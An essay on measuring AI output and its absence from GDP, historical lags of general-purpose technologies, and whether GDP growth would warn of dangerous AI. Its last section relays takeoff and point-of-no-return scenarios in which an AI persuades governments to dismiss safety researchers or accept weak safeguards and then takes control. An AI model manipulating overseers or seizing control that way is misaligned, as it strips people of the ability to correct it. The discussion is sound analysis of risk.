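*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses computing capacity, rather than user surveys, to estimate how much AI the United States produces. It takes projections of the electricity used by AI data centres, works out how many hours of each type of chip that electricity could run, and values those hours at market rental rates. By this estimate, spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. These figures include what companies would have paid to rent the chips they own. Computing capacity grew faster than spending, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

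Companies use this capacity to train new models and to run models that answer requests, which is called inference. Almost nobody outside the companies knows how they divide it, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split, based on anecdotal accounts.

They measure the price of inference with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They group the models by benchmark performance and record the lowest price per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each group. A chained Fisher index of these prices falls by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens as the year before. Models also use about 2.2 times as many tokens per benchmark answer each year, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token.

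| Step | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Tokens per dollar at fixed benchmark performance | 35 times |
| Tokens used per answer | 2.2 times |
| Answers per dollar | 35 / 2.2 ≈ 16 times |
| Spending on inference | 2.4 times |
| Total answers | 16 × 2.4 ≈ 39 times |

The price of an answer therefore falls by about 94% a year. If answers hadn't become longer, the same method would have given about 85-fold growth instead of 39-fold.

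For training, they use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. Combined with the tripling of capacity, this makes training output grow nearly ninefold. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, and a 24-fold increase matches their figure of almost 2,300% growth in total AI output. This average also explains why the growth rate is much higher than a tripling of both capacity and efficiency would suggest.

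The 2,300% figure depends on how one averages. Output would grow 30-fold if companies spent 70% on inference, and 18-fold if they spent 30%. A Fisher index, which handles such different growth rates better than a simple average, gives about 18-fold growth even with an equal split. AI output is growing very fast by any of these calculations, but 2,300% is not a precise estimate.

Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells AI. According to the paper, he did this research in his other roles at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Most of the data come from sources outside Anthropic, such as Epoch AI, so others can check them.

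### Why so little of this appears in GDP

Firms buy most AI services to make something else, so GDP counts AI as an input, like the flour in a loaf of bread. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI and sells $10 million of legal advice to households. GDP includes only the $10 million. If statisticians discovered that the AI was 16 times as good as they had thought, they would raise their estimates of the AI industry's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount. The two changes would cancel out, so real GDP would stay the same unless statisticians also found that the advice had improved.

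Even a perfect price index for AI would fix only part of the problem. It would change GDP directly where AI is a final product, such as when households subscribe to it, foreigners buy it or companies invest in new models. Where AI helps to make something else, such as medical diagnoses or legal advice, statisticians need to measure the quality of that product, which is much harder.

Korinek and McKelvey therefore also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories were on an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is everything it produces minus those imports, whether its customers are households or firms. Training counts as investment in models. For 2025 the calculation is:

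| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The figure for services is the cost of inference computing plus an assumed markup of 50%. Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% a year, and real AI GDP by about 2,600%. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in AI passed straight into final products, US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that AI currently distorts the headline figures much.

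The 2024 bound shows how weighting by spending reduces a huge growth rate. AI GDP was about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023 and 0.35% in 2024. In a Fisher index with those weights, a 27-fold increase adds about two percentage points to total growth.

### Whether 39 times the output is worth 39 times as much

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the GDP of the United States. That is implausibly high as a measure of what AI was worth to the people using it. As in Trammell's example of an ocean of orange juice, the calculation values a huge quantity of output at the price people paid when it was scarce.

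Conversable Economist similarly objects that quality adjustment describes what suppliers produce, not how much buyers value it. More speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and very little after that. The fall in price supports this objection, because a firm keeps using AI until one more answer is worth only what it costs. If the cost falls to a sixteenth of last year's, the firm will start using AI for tasks that weren't previously worth the money, so most of the additional answers will be worth much less than last year's answers.

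Hausman's work offers a way to estimate this. If the price falls to a sixteenth and use rises 39-fold along an unchanging demand curve, each 1% fall in price increases use by about 1.3%. If that response is the same at every price, consumer surplus equals spending divided by 0.3 (1.3 minus 1), or about three times spending. Surplus would then grow as fast as spending, 2.4-fold a year. This is only an illustration, because new users and new uses have also shifted the demand curve, but it shows that 39 times the output can be worth less than three times as much.

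The consumer surveys also suggest that value is growing more slowly than inference output. If output kept growing 39-fold a year, it would have risen more than elevenfold between July 2025 and March 2026. Over those eight months, the average user's valuation rose by 27% and the total surplus by 48%. The surveys cover individuals and cap valuations at $500 a month, so they could miss large gains among firms and the heaviest users, but those gains would have to be enormous for total value to have kept pace with output.

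Korinek and McKelvey accept that benchmark performance is an uncertain guide to economic value, and they say their figures show the potential for a rapid impact. AI models can do very well on tests before they become useful at work, and people often use an expensive model for simple tasks that a cheaper one could do.

The 39-fold figure could be too low in one respect. A model that can do a job no earlier model could do is a new product, as the mobile phone once was. Korinek and McKelvey add a new performance group to their index a month after it appears, far sooner than official statisticians added mobile phones, but like the statisticians they leave out the gain from its arrival. If AI's main benefit comes from new abilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones, a price index that holds performance fixed leaves out that benefit.

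### Counting AI in official accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP, now lists AI as a separate type of software and recommends treating data as an asset. In a comment on Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count*, the economist Carol Corrado (2025) calls the separate software category "next to useless". She points out that companies now build AI into existing products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. An accountant then has to decide whether an AI assistant in a word processor is new AI software or an improvement to the word processor.

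Coyle and Poquiz consider such categories only a beginning. They compare AI to the steam engine. A table of what industries bought from each other would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. They want statistical agencies to record the AI services that firms buy, the tasks that workers do and how long those tasks take. Time matters because some of the largest benefits may be the hours people save on unpaid paperwork or housework.

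They also warn that real improvements can reduce measured output. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a symptom is harmless, the patient may skip a paid appointment, and GDP falls although the patient is no worse off. Accountants often value public services by what they cost to provide, so a school or hospital that uses AI to do the same work with fewer staff can appear to produce less.

Corrado agrees that the accounts change too slowly but defends the existing framework. She argues that if AI lowers an industry's costs, the industry's TFP will rise whether or not anyone has classified the software correctly. Coyle and Poquiz reply in effect that TFP doesn't show how AI produced the saving. Corrado accepts this, but says that policymakers also need to know how much a technology matters overall. She and her colleagues found that making and using software and software research accounted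 for about half of the growth in US labour productivity outside farming from 2017 to 2024. That figure covers all software, so it doesn't show how much of the growth was due to AI.

Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account, a set of tables that statisticians publish alongside GDP without changing the headline figure. The United States already has one for the digital economy. An AI account could report computing capacity, spending and quality-adjusted output, and it would include answers given to free users, because those use computing power too. This seems a sensible way to track production, but it wouldn't show what the production is worth. They also point out that statisticians took decades to start counting research and development as investment, so an account begun only once AI dominates the economy might come too late to be useful.

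### When the price approaches zero

Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, doubts that better-known uses of AI will ever raise measured growth much. One of his two reasons, given in the Taipei Times, is that much economic activity is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If two opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage, nor do rival marketing departments that both use it. In these cases GDP may correctly show no benefit, whereas a measure of AI output would count the work done for both sides.

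His other reason is that the greatest benefits may cost almost nothing. He writes that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." He imagines that by 2070 AI has led to a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, made in automated factories with cheap fusion power. The drug would be so cheap that it would hardly count in GDP.

Cheap products make up little of current spending, as Turner says. But if the drug is expensive at first, chain-weighting counts the growth in its use while people still spend a lot on it, and that growth stays in real GDP after the patent expires and the price collapses. GDP misses almost all of the benefit only if the drug is nearly free from the start. Economists would then need something like Hausman's virtual price or a GDP-B survey to estimate it.

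A product can also take up a larger share of spending as it gets cheaper. Light's share fell in Britain, but AI's has risen so far. The price of AI at fixed performance has been falling by 94% a year, yet spending on it has more than doubled annually, and AI GDP rose from about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023 to 0.8% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey think the price could eventually fall more slowly if AI can replace workers, because buyers would then compare its cost with wages rather than with last year's models. In that case, much more of the growth in AI output would show up in GDP.

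## How long a new technology takes to appear in GDP

AI might barely show in GDP because of faulty prices, but also because it is still early. Before a new technology raises measured output, someone has to invent it, engineers have to make it reliable and cheap enough to use, and firms have to adopt it, reorganise work around it, and sell more or better products. Each step can take decades, and some of the gain can be lost along the way.

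### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam later added to the growth of British output per worker. The estimate counts both the increase in engine power per worker and the falling cost of that power, and it includes steam railways.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
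|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

The peak came about a hundred years after Watt's invention, mainly because early engines ran at low pressure and burned so much coal that water power remained cheaper for many uses. In a Manchester textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more power than water wheels did.

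Even at its peak, steam added less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Over the whole 150 years, it raised output per worker by a little over a fifth. Crafts leaves out indirect benefits, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities, which he thinks were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards. He also doesn't try to estimate how Britain would have grown without steam. In Arab News' *A world of abundance?*, Diane Coyle accepts that the measured gains from steam and electricity were surprisingly modest, but says it would be absurd to conclude that these technologies weren't transformative.

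With electricity, the longest delay came at the reorganisation step. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations for lighting in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors provided less than half a percent of the mechanical power in US factories (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Their share was about 5% in 1899. Only 3% of American homes had electric light that year (David, 1990). The motors' share reached 78% in 1929, 45 years after a motor was first used in a factory, according to Devine (1983).

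In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, because their buildings were still usable and replacing them wasn't profitable. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the others.

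Total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing but by only about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

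In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David compares the spread of computers in the late 1980s to that of electric motors in factories around 1900. He thinks that personal computers at first changed the look of office documents more than the organisation of office work. Firms bought general-purpose machines and spent a lot of time learning to use them, adapting them and replacing their software.

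The acceleration came within a decade of Solow's remark. Crafts reproduces estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for US businesses outside farming:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity (% a year) | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Part due to making and using computers, software and telecoms equipment (points) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

Information technology accounts for all of the acceleration after 1995. It also accounts for half the growth from 1974 to 1990, when its contribution was already nearly twice that of steam at its peak. So computers were in the productivity statistics when Solow made his remark, but few people noticed because other sources of growth had become so weak. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from them.

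He puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and considers the effect of computers fast by comparison. These three cases are weak evidence that the delay for AI will be shorter still. They are also a biased sample, because historians study the delays of technologies that eventually succeeded and leave out the many that disappointed at first and never improved.

### The productivity J-curve

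Reorganisation also distorts the figures while it is happening. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that firms adopting a major new technology have to train workers, redesign procedures and develop new products. This work is an investment, but much of it never appears as one in company or national accounts.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. What they develop is worth what it cost, but no accountant records it.

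| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% in year 2 and rises by 17% in year 4. But the firm never became less productive, and the extra five units in year 4 are the return on 20 units of hidden investment. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

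For a single kind of capital, the error in TFP growth is

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (g(I) − g(K))

Here h is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, s is measured investment as a share of output, g(I) is the growth rate of investment, and g(K) is the growth rate of the capital stock. If investment equals 1% of output and grows by 50% a year, the capital stock grows by 20%, and each measured dollar comes with three hidden ones, official figures understate TFP growth by 3 × 1% × (50% − 20%), or 0.9 percentage points. Later, when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, official figures overstate TFP growth. The error disappears when the two grow at the same rate.

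To estimate h, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare companies' stock market values with the assets on their books and treat part of the excess as hidden capital. According to a later abstract of the paper, corrected US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Corrected TFP therefore grew about 0.3 points a year faster than official TFP over that period, mostly because of software.

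They also asked whether hidden investment in AI could explain why US growth had slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17. The difference was worth about $107 billion in 2017, and companies' measured investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion a year. To explain the gap, each measured dollar would have needed to come with another $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this possible for 2017, since an earlier study had valued each dollar of computer investment at as much as $11.80. But AI investment in the years before was far too small to explain the slowdown.

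The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they pay too much for technology shares, the method counts part of a bubble as hidden capital. This is a serious problem for applying it to AI now, because AI and technology companies accounted for about three quarters of the rise in the S&P 500 in 2025, according to Coyle's article. The J-curve also predicts a later rise in measured productivity only if the hidden investments pay off.

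### AI in the official figures to late 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts US growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second. Quarterly figures vary a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The bureau first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised the figure by 0.9 points within a month. Nobody could tell from a few quarters of data whether Jones and Tonetti's forecast that AI will add about 0.2 points a year until 2040 is right.

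So far, AI appears in GDP most clearly when companies build it, before anyone has used it to produce anything. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment excluding housing grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the first estimate, the fastest since 2020. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) gives growth rates of 37.4% for information processing equipment, 9.6% for software and 7.5% for research and development.

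These rates overstate the contribution to GDP because many of the chips are imported. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians then subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. Rainey notes that net exports weighed on growth in the third quarter as chip imports surged. The imports didn't themselves reduce GDP, because the subtraction only removes foreign production already counted under investment.

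Subtracting imports can greatly reduce the estimated contribution of AI investment to GDP growth. If information processing equipment made up 2% of GDP, 37.4% growth in spending on it would add about 0.75 percentage points to annual GDP growth. If three quarters of the additional equipment were imported, the contribution would fall to about 0.2 points. These shares are only illustrative, but an estimate of AI's contribution to growth means little unless readers know how imports were treated.

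Productivity is a better guide to whether using AI has raised output. US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up 0.1% (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). That figure came out before the upward revision to GDP and will probably be revised up too. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

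This improvement is real, but it began three years before ChatGPT was released. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, when AI use was far more common but growth was slightly below the average since 2019. AI could have raised growth while something else lowered it, but the totals show no sign of an acceleration that needs AI to explain it.

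AI adoption is also still limited. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. In Britain, Coyle and Poquiz compare two official surveys from 2023 and 2024, in which about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. The share was about 12% in construction and 34% in transport, storage and communication. In such surveys, a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so they are a poor measure of how far firms have reorganised.

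### Where a gain can stop

Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look for the later steps. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix it when it doesn't. If coding takes a little over a third of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole process becomes about 1.3 times as fast. This matches the rise in releases, although coding activity isn't quite the same as speed. The lack of extra downloads points to a different limit, which may be that people didn't want more software, or didn't want the software that AI made it easy to write.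 The study can't show how much AI added to GDP, because downloads aren't sales and companies write a lot of software for their own use, but it does show that a very large gain at one step can become a modest one two steps later.

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), Dourado makes a similar argument about the whole economy, asking what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He examines the large sectors one by one, because only they can change GDP much, and concludes that information technology hasn't removed their main bottlenecks.

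In housing, he blames land-use rules, which depend on local politics. In energy, anyone who wants to build a power plant or a transmission line faces years of permits, opposition and lawsuits. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years when he wrote. AI might help discover drugs, but he says the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. He thinks AI will certainly disrupt the media, but the media make up perhaps 2% of world GDP, and he already has more to read and watch than he wants.

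This is the Baumol effect with politics as the bottleneck, and it is the best explanation of how AI could be very capable and still add little to GDP. It is weaker as a long-run forecast. Some of his examples concern the spread of information rather than physical or legal limits. He expected the internet to break American estate agents' hold on home sales, but they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes, and he concludes that AI won't break it either. But an AI system that could negotiate a sale and complete the paperwork would replace much more of an agent's work than a listings website does. Governments may also change rules once the cost of keeping them becomes obvious. A country that tolerates slow permits when they reduce its growth by half a percentage point might not tolerate them if its neighbours were growing by 10% a year.

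He also dismisses the productivity revival of 1995 to 2005 as arguably due to the opening of China's economy, but in the estimates that Crafts reproduces, information technology accounts for most of the growth in the revival's first six years. Growth slowed again afterwards, though, which fits his broader point.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* argues that demand for AI could make the semiconductor industry, which Dourado leaves out, the main source of faster growth even if the large sectors stagnate. This could happen by around 2040 if the industry grows by 30% a year, or by around 2030 if it doubles every year. The industry's share of spending would also have to rise, which it would not do if chip prices fell as fast as output rose. An industry with 0.5% of spending adds only 0.15 percentage points to growth when its output rises by 30%,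 and it would need 10% of spending to add three points.

### Delayed, unmeasured or small

David describes three explanations economists gave for Solow's paradox. Some thought the statistics missed the gains from computers, some thought enthusiasts had oversold the technology, and others, including David, thought the gains would take time. The same explanations could apply to AI, and more than one of them can be true.

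A delay between AI's adoption and its effect on GDP fits the evidence to late 2026 well. Only about a fifth of firms use AI, and the electric motor didn't transform factories until long after it had reached that share. AI could spread faster, since people can use it on computers they already own, and a system that can do a whole job might fit into an existing firm much as a new employee does. But supporters of this explanation can use it to excuse any disappointing figure, so it is testable only if they say which firms should improve and when. A delay is also little reassurance if AI becomes dangerous before its effects appear in GDP.

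To test the delay explanation, statisticians would need the records of tasks and working hours that Coyle and Poquiz call for, including staff time spent on training and redesign. If the explanation is right, TFP growth should speed up first in the firms that reorganised first, some years after they started. Researchers would also need figures from before adoption, because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and to grow faster anyway. If firms that had finished reorganising ten years earlier were still doing no better than similar firms that hadn't, delay would no longer be a good explanation.

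There is less evidence so far that the gains exist but go unmeasured, at least for consumers. In the survey estimates in the previous section, consumer surplus from AI rose by only about 0.2% of US GDP over eight months. Syverson, cited by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, also found that unmeasured quality improvements and free digital products were probably too small to explain the slowdown in productivity before 2018. Unmeasured gains at work are harder to rule out. If measured output stayed flat while AI users finished the same work in fewer hours, or while patients recovered faster at the same cost, the statistics would be missing real gains.

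The third possibility is that AI's effect on output is small because it speeds up work that wasn't holding production back. The pattern in the software study would then appear across the economy, with much more activity but few additional products that anyone wants, even in firms that have used AI heavily for years. AI could still be important. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more for well-being than faster growth, if AI-based research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life. To detect that gain, economists would have to track death rates and years of good health, which GDP doesn't record.

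## Whether GDP growth would give warning of dangerous AI

If there is a long delay between AI gaining new capabilities and those capabilities adding to output, faster GDP growth may not reveal dangerous AI while people can still do something about it. This is a more serious problem than the difficulty the delay creates for economists who study productivity.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

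"Takeoff" is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But people rarely specified what would have to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

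*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Christiano also expected output to double in eight years (9% a year) before it doubled in two (41% a year). A slow takeoff by his definition could be over within a few years, so Bostrom would have called it moderate.

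Christiano chose an economic marker because much faster growth is one simple consequence of extremely powerful AI. He thought it would be a good indicator of the other consequences, including large military advantages. He also expected growth to rise in stages, since a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be easier to build and still very useful. Before any AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, he expected a weaker one to make it grow by perhaps 50%, probably some years earlier.

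If Christiano is right that takeoff will be slow, the most dangerous systems will appear in a world that AI has already visibly changed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a long debate about his essay, a slow takeoff would let researchers test AI systems a little less capable than people and give governments time to respond. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have to solve the safety problems in advance, while most people still believed that transformative AI was decades away.

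Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in that debate, has written about the dangers of AI for decades and expects it to destroy the world. He doubted that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful as a better one. Chimpanzees' brains are much like humans', he argued, but chimpanzees haven't built even a tenth of what humans have. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, whereas AI companies will be trying to make their products useful at every stage. That is a good reason not to rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't establish how useful the intermediate systems will be.

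Even steady progress in AI can leave little time between the first unusual growth figures and a year in which the economy doubles. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, says that AI could grow for years as a tiny part of the economy and affect total output only at the end. A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, tests this with a simple model in which AI can fully replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output. For example, suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output is multiplied by the same factor each year. The table shows growth in total output before the first year in which the economy doubles.

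| AI output each year | Growth three years before | Two years before | One year before | Over all four preceding years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the last | 10% | 23% | 52% | 119% |
| 5 times the last | 4% | 8% | 28% | 49% |
| 10 times the last | 3% | 4% | 14% | 26% |

Only the first row counts as a slow takeoff, because it is the only one where output doubles in the preceding four years. In the last row, AI improves no more suddenly than in the others, but growth looks ordinary two years before the economy doubles.

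The reply gives reasons why the real economy might accelerate more gradually. People and AI may complement each other, so AI would add to output before it could fully replace anyone. Companies would also need time to build computers. But most AI systems could end up working on AI research, which would speed up AI progress long before AI did much of the world's other work. The reply's author raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, though most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary.

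### Growth and loss of control as separate effects

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) accepts that events could unfold as Christiano describes. But he argues that people should care about the point of no return, after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that GDP growth is only loosely related to it. The point of no return could come well before any visible catastrophe, for instance when a company finishes training a hostile system or deploys it. It could also be a long period in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

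He starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of AI, because he doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could accelerate the world economy within about twenty years. An AI-induced point of no return would also result from AI's abilities. But the two effects may require different abilities and may follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects both effects to arrive together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

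Two hypothetical timelines show why the delays matter. Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2030, but companies take six years to adopt it. In 2033 a more advanced AI becomes able to take control, and doing so takes one year. The point of no return comes in 2034, two years before growth speeds up in 2036, even though the economically useful AI existed first. If companies took only two years to adopt it, growth would speed up in 2032 and people would have two years' warning.

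Kokotajlo writes that uncertainty is on his side. Uncertainty does support his claim that GDP is a noisy indicator, since two dates can differ in many ways, but it does not show which date is likely to come first. His argument about the order relies on a list of scenarios, which depend mainly on three kinds of mechanism.

Gaining political influence may be much easier than automating an economy. To replace millions of workers, AI has to cost less than they do, but a single system advising a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. A hostile AI whose only opponents were a small group of safety researchers wouldn't need an army. It might only have to persuade those in power to keep ignoring them. A company or government that dismissed the risks could do something similar with weaker AI, by using its models to win the argument. Persuasive AI might also damage public reasoning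 so badly that people couldn't agree on safety measures. Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than speeding up economic growth. Kokotajlo estimates that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can noticeably accelerate world output.

Developers might also choose not to sell the technology. In a cold war between great powers, governments could keep most of the best AI research for themselves, so the economy would have far less AI than researchers knew how to build.

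Slow deployment could also mean that dangerous AI arrived before GDP growth rose, even if everything were for sale. Companies would have to design and test new products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms. If AI also sped up research, better systems might appear faster than companies could deploy the old ones, and one of them might be dangerous before its predecessors had raised growth.

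These mechanisms are not equally convincing. Every important technology described in the previous section took years to deploy, whereas a cold war is a specific political condition that may never arise. The political scenarios are the hardest to assess, because nobody knows how much AI would help someone take or keep power. Kokotajlo also defines "noticeably faster" growth as about 9% a year or more, so a rise from 3% to 5% before the point of no return would not contradict him, even though governments would probably notice it.

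### Slow takeoff without early growth, and the reverse

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the first potential point of no return than by GDP growth. The takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures give people a chance to learn, many people worry about AI, several groups are close to the frontier, their AI systems differ from one another, and the world is already strange. He admits that these conditions are imprecise, but they describe more directly whether people could prepare.

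Two scenarios illustrate how Kokotajlo's definition and Christiano's can disagree. In the first, companies take several years to deploy new AI widely enough to affect world output. By the time a dangerous system exists, weaker ones have earned large profits, there have been several alarming failures, and everyone is worried. This is a slow takeoff by Kokotajlo's definition. But the dangerous system needs much less time to neutralise its opposition than companies need to deploy robots and self-driving cars. When output speeds up, research has also sped up, and annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's definition.

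In the second scenario, a government works with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's largest computing centres. Together they scale up existing designs and create an AI as capable as a person. An hour of its thought costs $10,000, which is far too expensive for most jobs, but it is good at predicting how people will behave. It persuades the government that the existing safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes with little warning. High costs, scarce computing power and the remaining restrictions then hold back the economy, so world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though people had no time to prepare.

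The second scenario is the stronger argument against relying on GDP as a warning sign. In the first, growth gives no warning, but people have other warnings. In the second, growth rises gradually, but only after it is too late to act on it.

Davidson faced the same choice of marker in a later report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy. He considered measuring the time between annual growth of 5% and 30%, which would be easy to observe. He instead chose the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, because AI capabilities might increase extremely fast while bottlenecks limited or delayed the rise in GDP. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

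Davidson's best guess was that this would take about three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He believed that AI at the end of this period would very likely be able to disempower humanity. If companies took three years to put the first of these systems to work, then in the median case almost no time would pass between the first large effect on GDP and AI with that ability. Davidson's calculation does not model most delays in deployment and cannot predict when AI will become good at deceiving people, so it is better evidence about the length of the period than about the order of events.

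### Whether conquest came before growth

Kokotajlo offers the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth sped up strongly only around 1850. For many societies, something like a point of no return had passed at least a century before that acceleration. That point could also come quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years.

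A reader disputed this, arguing that growth was already exceptional by 1700. The reader used population estimates, many from the Maddison project, a collection of long-run economic data. Population is a rough guide to output before the industrial revolution because most extra output then went to feeding more people.

| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
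| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Growth of 0.14% a year was fast by premodern standards, though it seems tiny today. At that rate, the world's population would have risen about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while common estimates put the actual rise nearer 50-fold. The United Kingdom was therefore growing unusually fast before 1500, and its growth rate nearly tripled over the next two centuries.

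Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, which grew by 0.27% a year in the 16th century, 0.12% from 1600 to 1650 and 0.40% from 1650 to 1700. Someone living at the time could have dismissed everything before the last figure as recovery and noise. The reader replied with a modern equivalent, in which US output doubles in 15 years (about 5% growth a year) and again in seven (about 10%), and the world becomes obviously strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo found this reasonable and concluded that history gave less support than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

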